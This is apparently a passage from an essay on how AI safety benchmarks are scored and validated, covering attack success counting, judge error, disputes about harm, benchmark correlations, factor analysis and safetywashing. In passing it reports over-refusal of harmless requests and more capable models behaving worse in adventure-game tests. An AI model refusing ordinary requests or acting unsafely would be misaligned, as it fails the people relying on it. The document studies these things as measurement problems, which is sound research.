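Researchers may count success differently. One team might ask for each harmful goal once, while another tries many times and counts the goal as met if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

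$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A published comparison in effect gave one method 392 attempts per goal and its rival one. Either limit may suit a particular threat, since some attackers can keep trying, but success rates measured under different limits should not be compared.

Errors in judging can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose two systems really misbehave in half of all attempts, and a judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. For system A, the judge catches 76% of the real failures and wrongly flags 16% of the acceptable replies. For system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The reported rates are then

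$$0.5\times0.76+0.5\times0.16=0.46 \qquad 0.5\times0.90+0.5\times0.30=0.60$$

B looks worse although the systems are equally safe. Researchers can check for this problem by reporting the judge's accuracy on each system separately.

People who disagree about harm can work together on the counting rule, and on the judge's errors once they have a definition to check its labels against, but they may disagree about which prompts belong in the test. One published set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In the same set's category for political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only 1 of 10 prompts where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They considered 7 borderline and 2 clearly acceptable. A model that answers such prompts gets a worse safety score for doing something many people would not call harmful.

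The definition of success can be contested too, but many studies never state one. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define the undesirable behaviour and the kind of attack they are concerned about before calculating a rate. They do not object to red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, because finding one example does not require a comparison.

### Whether people agree about severe cases

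A defender of current benchmarks can reply that disputes about harm concern borderline cases. Almost everyone thinks a chatbot should not help someone traffic a child, whichever account of harm they hold. If a benchmark contains only cases this clear, its makers may not need to choose between the accounts.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected ratings that bear on this reply. They used a language model to write prompts at 11 levels of harm, from 0 (completely benign) to 1 (unmistakably harmful), and selected 150. Then 100 people in the United States each rated every prompt from 0 to 100. They disagreed more about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8 than about the others. One prompt that divided them asked which objects academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

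Features of the prompts accounted for about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' personal traits accounted for about 2%, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Prompts about harm to children, self-harm and crime scored higher. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Some traits also affected how people responded to particular subjects. For instance, the weight that raters gave to harm to children varied slightly with their politics, ethnicity and sexual orientation.

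Some of the disagreement was consistent enough to predict. GPT-4.1's predictions of a person's ratings for other prompts were off by about 20 points on average when it was given 100 of that person's own ratings, and by about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. But this improvement does not show that people have different concepts of harm, because a person who gives high numbers to everything is also easy to predict. The raters judged requests without seeing any replies, and two people may have scored a request differently because they imagined different users asking it.

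The ratings are weak evidence that people agree about severe cases, because the researchers deliberately included few severe prompts. They aimed for 1% of the 150 prompts at the most harmful level and 2% at the next, or four or five in total. The rating scale also limits disagreement near its ends. If the average rating is 95 out of 100, the standard deviation cannot exceed $\sqrt{95\times5}\approx22$, whereas at an average of 50 it can reach 50. Some of the apparent agreement about extreme prompts could come from this limit. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell from American raters how judgements vary between cultures.

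It is still plausible that most people agree about many severe cases, and a company can use those cases to set a minimum standard without choosing a full account of harm. Such cases may be less useful for ranking the best systems. In HELM Safety, almost every model passed three of the datasets, and the remaining differences came from HarmBench, which includes both dangerous requests and requests involving copyright. A difference of a few points on such a test could depend mostly on items that people disagree about including in a safety score.

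People can agree, without a theory of harm, that releasing a dangerous virus would be a disaster, and still disagree about whether a chatbot's reply contributed to it. If the chatbot repeats laboratory instructions from a textbook, someone who rates content may call the reply severely harmful, while someone who measures uplift may find that it made no difference. Adding requests about worse outcomes to a benchmark would not settle which of them is right.

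## Whether correlations between benchmarks can settle what they measure

Someone who rates the content of a chatbot's replies and someone who measures uplift may never agree on what harm is, but they can run their tests on the same models and compare the scores. If both tests rank the models in the same order, the dispute may matter less than it seemed. Some researchers hope such comparisons can also show what a benchmark measures, regardless of its name.

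### Which tests ought to agree

Convergent and discriminant validity together require tests of one construct to agree more with one another than with tests of other constructs. Suppose a researcher gives 50 models two reasoning tests and one safety test. Here are three sets of correlations she might find:

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning A and reasoning B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
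| Reasoning A and safety | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning B and safety | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

She would expect result 1 from the tests' names. In result 2, the safety test correlates with the reasoning tests almost as strongly as they correlate with each other. The safety test may also measure reasoning, or scores on all three tests may depend on something more general.

In result 3, scores on the two reasoning tests barely correlate, but scores on reasoning A correlate with scores on the safety test. If reasoning A and the safety test are multiple-choice and reasoning B requires written answers, the format may explain the pattern. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check this. Researchers measure each of several attributes by several methods, then see whether scores correlate more strongly when tests share an attribute or when they share a method.

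### Fifty-six benchmarks

AI benchmarks don't come in such tidy sets, and hardly any have a validated test to compare them with. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, noted what each benchmark's makers said it measured, and gave similar claims the same label. For example, they labelled both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as "safety detection". They used four labels for capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven for safety, such as refusal, bias and privacy.

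They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best model was barely ahead of the median one and four because scores depended too much on the form of the answer. In one of the latter four, models were told to reply with a single word, although 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

Among the 48 remaining benchmarks, capability tests with the same label ranked the models similarly. But only the summarization tests produced rankings distinct from those of other capabilities. Rankings from reasoning tests matched those from knowledge tests about as closely as they matched one another, so they give little reason to think that the two sets measure different things.

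By contrast, two safety tests with the same label, whether refusal, bias or safety detection, often had a correlation near zero or even a negative one. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests that shared their label, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

Desai and colleagues also used item response theory to predict whether individual answers would be correct, once with a single ability for each pair of tests and once with a separate ability for each test. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Among tests with the same label, using separate abilities raised this rate by 0.012 on average for capability tests and by 0.032 for safety tests. Both gains are small, but they fit the pattern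 in the rankings.

Format mattered too, as in result 3. Tests that used a language model as judge tended to agree with each other, and sharing a judge predicted agreement better than sharing a label did. In the bias tests, a benchmark's results for gender agreed more closely with its own results for race than with another benchmark's results for gender.

The method can also show that a benchmark's name is misleading. BBQ, for example, is a set of questions meant to detect social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias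 result that companies report when they release a model.

### When the parts need not agree

Desai and colleagues warn against concluding from weak correlations that the safety tests are badly made, because the correlations may reflect the concept of safety rather than poor measurement. They compare safety with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, which need not rise and fall together. Doctors want to know about both, so they wouldn't drop heart rate from the score because it failed to correlate with muscle tone.

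Harm could be like this. Of the two imaginary chatbots compared earlier, A was more offensive and B gave more help with causing injury. If many models showed the same trade-off, tests of these two behaviours would correlate negatively. Someone who considers both behaviours harmful would still want to include both in the total. Convergent analysis assumes that tests with the same label measure a shared property, but whether the parts of harm must share one depends on what harm means.

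Other studies also provide evidence against a single safety attribute. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor (an unobserved quantity inferred from correlations) explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. Stewart and colleagues rejected a single factor even within HarmBench.

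These studies can differ on how many attributes a pattern contains. Over-refusal benchmarks penalize a model for declining harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on refusal and terribly on over-refusal. Desai and colleagues found that refusal and over-refusal needed to be treated as separate abilities more than any other pair of labels did. But their statistical model cannot represent a single tendency that raises one score and lowers the other. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a model that can, and it places HarmBench and an over-refusal benchmark at opposite ends of one factor, "refusal strictness".

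### Why good models are good at most things

Scores on nearly all capability tests rise together, and this is the strongest pattern in benchmark data. The research organization Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Charles Spearman described the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904, and it is the basis for the general factor $g$ in psychology. Researchers often look for a counterpart to $g$ in AI with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. If ten tests all correlate at 0.7, this sum accounts for 73% of the total variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation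 among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), put the factor's share at 66%, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples.

This factor need not be general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the statistical fact that scores rise together from the theory that a single capacity causes this. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the fact could be true without the theory. If there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test adds up 60 of them chosen at random, any two tests will share about 36 skills. Their scores will then correlate at about $36/60 = 0.6$, although no general ability exists.

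Time can have a similar effect. Suppose older models average 40% on two tests and newer ones average 60%. Within each generation, scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and doing well on one test says nothing about the other. If half the models belong to each generation, the correlation across all of them is

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 5^2} = 0.8$$

because each generation's average is 10 points from the overall average. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering many years will correlate more for this reason.

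Training data could also make benchmark scores rise together, just as exposure to exam questions could link scores on tests of reasoning and working memory. Models learn from overlapping internet text, and developers train them with well-known benchmarks in mind.

The general factor may also explain less than it used to. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 on, when companies began to release models specialized for reasoning. The later figure comes from four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

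Researchers who accept a general factor can still disagree about what to call it. Ilić and Gignac preferred "achievement" to "intelligence" because their tests mostly reflected what models had learned, but the 66% figure is the same under either name.

### Taking account of model size

Larger models tend to do better at most tasks, so the general factor might be largely a measure of size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, built a "structured capabilities model" to separate the two. It starts from ordinary factor analysis, in which

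$$x = \Lambda f + e$$

Here $x$ is a list of one AI model's test scores, $f$ is a shorter list of its factors, and $e$ contains the errors peculiar to each test. The table $\Lambda$ contains the loadings, which say how strongly each test depends on each factor. Factor analysis usually ignores size. Scaling laws, which predict performance from size, usually have no separate place for a test's own quirks, such as a confusing answer format. Kearns keeps the errors and adds an equation for the factors:

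$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters, $w$ says how much each factor grows with size, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever size does not explain. Scores also follow an S-shaped curve, starting from the level a model would reach by guessing.

Kearns fitted the structured model to 4,395 AI models' results on 19 tasks, which ranged from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. Ordinary factor analysis of the results gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained and rose with model size. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%, and Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been a stand-in for model size.

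The results don't fully support that conclusion. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, almost the same as with size included. The curve, rather than size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. But a simpler check suggests that size explains some of the general pattern. After Kearns adjusted each task's scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

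Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. Their predictions were better than those of an earlier method based on principal components on 12 of 19 tasks, but the average improvement was well within what chance could produce. The structured model is still a sensible way to combine two kinds of knowledge. Kearns adds that the study is purely observational, so it cannot show that the factors cause the scores.

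### Safetywashing

If capability tests share a general factor, a safety test might measure it too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for the benchmarks of the time. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how strongly safety benchmarks correlated with that score. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to get better safety scores.

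| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Conduct in adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could train a bigger model, report a higher score on a test such as TruthfulQA and present this as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

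How closely a metric correlates with accuracy can depend as much on its formula as on its topic. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure, while another is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The first model scores $0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09$ and the second scores 0.24. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.955 across language models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

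A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability may still measure safety. Crash rates, for example, measure road safety even though better drivers have fewer crashes. Ren and colleagues define AI safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general capability. That definition suits a funder who wants to pay for improvements that bigger models won't bring anyway, but a hospital choosing a chatbot may care only that it gives fewer false answers, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation.

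Later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures AI agents' tendency towards unsafe behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited agent benchmarks and found that the correlation between capability and its misalignment measure weakened from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. Among models from the same company, the average correlation between capability and safety was close to zero. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one company to another, so a company's training choices may affect safety more than its models' capability does.

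These studies also classify tests differently. *PropensityBench* used the LMArena ratings, which are based on votes for the better of two replies, as its measure of general capability. Ren and colleagues had treated the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as a benchmark of alignment, and the votes cannot show which classification is right.

### The same correlations under different names

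Even perfect data from an unlimited number of models would leave some of these questions open, for a mathematical reason. Assume that the factors are uncorrelated, that each has a variance of 1, and that the errors are unrelated to the factors and to one another. The correlations between different tests are then the entries of $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$, where $\Lambda^\top$ is $\Lambda$ with its rows and columns swapped. Now let $R$ be any rotation, so that $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix $I$, which changes nothing it multiplies. Replacing $\Lambda$ with $\Lambda R$ gives

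$$(\Lambda R)(\Lambda R)^\top = \Lambda R R^\top \Lambda^\top = \Lambda\Lambda^\top$$

The new loadings describe different factors but imply exactly the same correlations.

Take two reasoning tests and two safety tests. Suppose an analyst finds the loadings on the left below. Rotating them by 45 degrees, with

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives the loadings on the right.

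| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.85 | −0.28 |
| Reasoning B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.85 | −0.28 |
| Safety A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Safety B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The correlation between two tests is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results. On the left, the reasoning tests correlate at $0.8^2+0.4^2=0.80$, and a reasoning test correlates with a safety test at $0.8\times0.4+0.4\times0.8=0.64$. On the right, the same two correlations are $0.85^2+0.28^2$ and $0.85^2-0.28^2$, which also come to 0.80 and 0.64, apart from rounding.

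An analyst reading the left side might call the factors "reasoning" and "safety", and say that every test needs some of each. Another analyst reading the right side might see "general capability", which helps equally on all four tests, and "caution", which helps on safety tests and hurts on reasoning tests. Only the second analyst believes in a general ability, but no score on these tests could favour one analyst over the other.

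The size of the largest factor also changes. On the left, each factor accounts for half of the variation they explain together, while on the right the first accounts for 90%. Principal component analysis makes the first component as large as possible, so it tends to produce a result like the one on the right. When an analysis has several factors, shares such as Kearns's 72% and 41% therefore depend partly on how the analyst rotates the factors.

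In a third description, the two factors correlate at 0.8, the reasoning tests depend only on one factor and the safety tests only on the other, and all loadings are 0.89. Two reasoning tests then correlate at $0.89^2\approx0.80$, and a reasoning test and a safety test correlate at $0.89^2\times0.8\approx0.64$. In this description, safety looks like an attribute separate from capability that capable models happen to have more of.

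Analysts often prefer the version of the factors in which each test depends mainly on one, because it is easier to interpret. They then name each factor by looking at which tests depend on it most. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component, barely distinguishable from noise, that seemed to reflect being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models, but someone else could have named the component after one of the skills.

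### What correlations can rule out

With enough models to exclude chance, the correlations do rule out the theory that the four tests measure one thing and differ only in their errors. If a single factor lay behind all four, each correlation would be the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor. Multiplying the correlation between the reasoning tests by the correlation between the safety tests would then give the same result as pairing each reasoning test with a different safety test and multiplying those two correlations. Here the first product is $0.80\times0.80=0.64$ and the second is $0.64\times0.64\approx0.41$.

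A theory can also be specific enough to exclude most rotations. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers state in advance which tests do not depend on which factors, and set those loadings to zero. The third description does this, which makes it testable. It requires the correlation between reasoning A and safety A, multiplied by the correlation between reasoning B and safety B, to equal the product for the opposite pairing (reasoning A with safety B, and reasoning B with safety A). If reasoning A correlated at 0.30 with safety B and the other correlations stayed the same, the products would be 0.41 and 0.19, and the description would be wrong. But the zeros come from the researchers' theory of reasoning and safety, much as the predictions in a nomological network come from a theory.

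Researchers could learn more by changing a model than by comparing more models, and they would not always have to look inside it. If training a model only on logic puzzles improved its safety scores, its scores on logic and safety tests would probably share a cause.

A correlation can therefore count against a benchmark only if its makers have said what its scores should and should not correlate with. A result like the one for BBQ is evidence against the claim that a bias test's scores don't depend on reasoning skill, but not against the claim that the test counts stereotyped answers.

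People can also accept a correlation and draw opposite conclusions from it. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models were better at recognizing moral norms but behaved worse in adventure games. Someone who thinks being ethical is largely a matter of knowing right from wrong could conclude that the more capable models were more ethical, while someone who judges ethics by conduct could conclude that they were less ethical.
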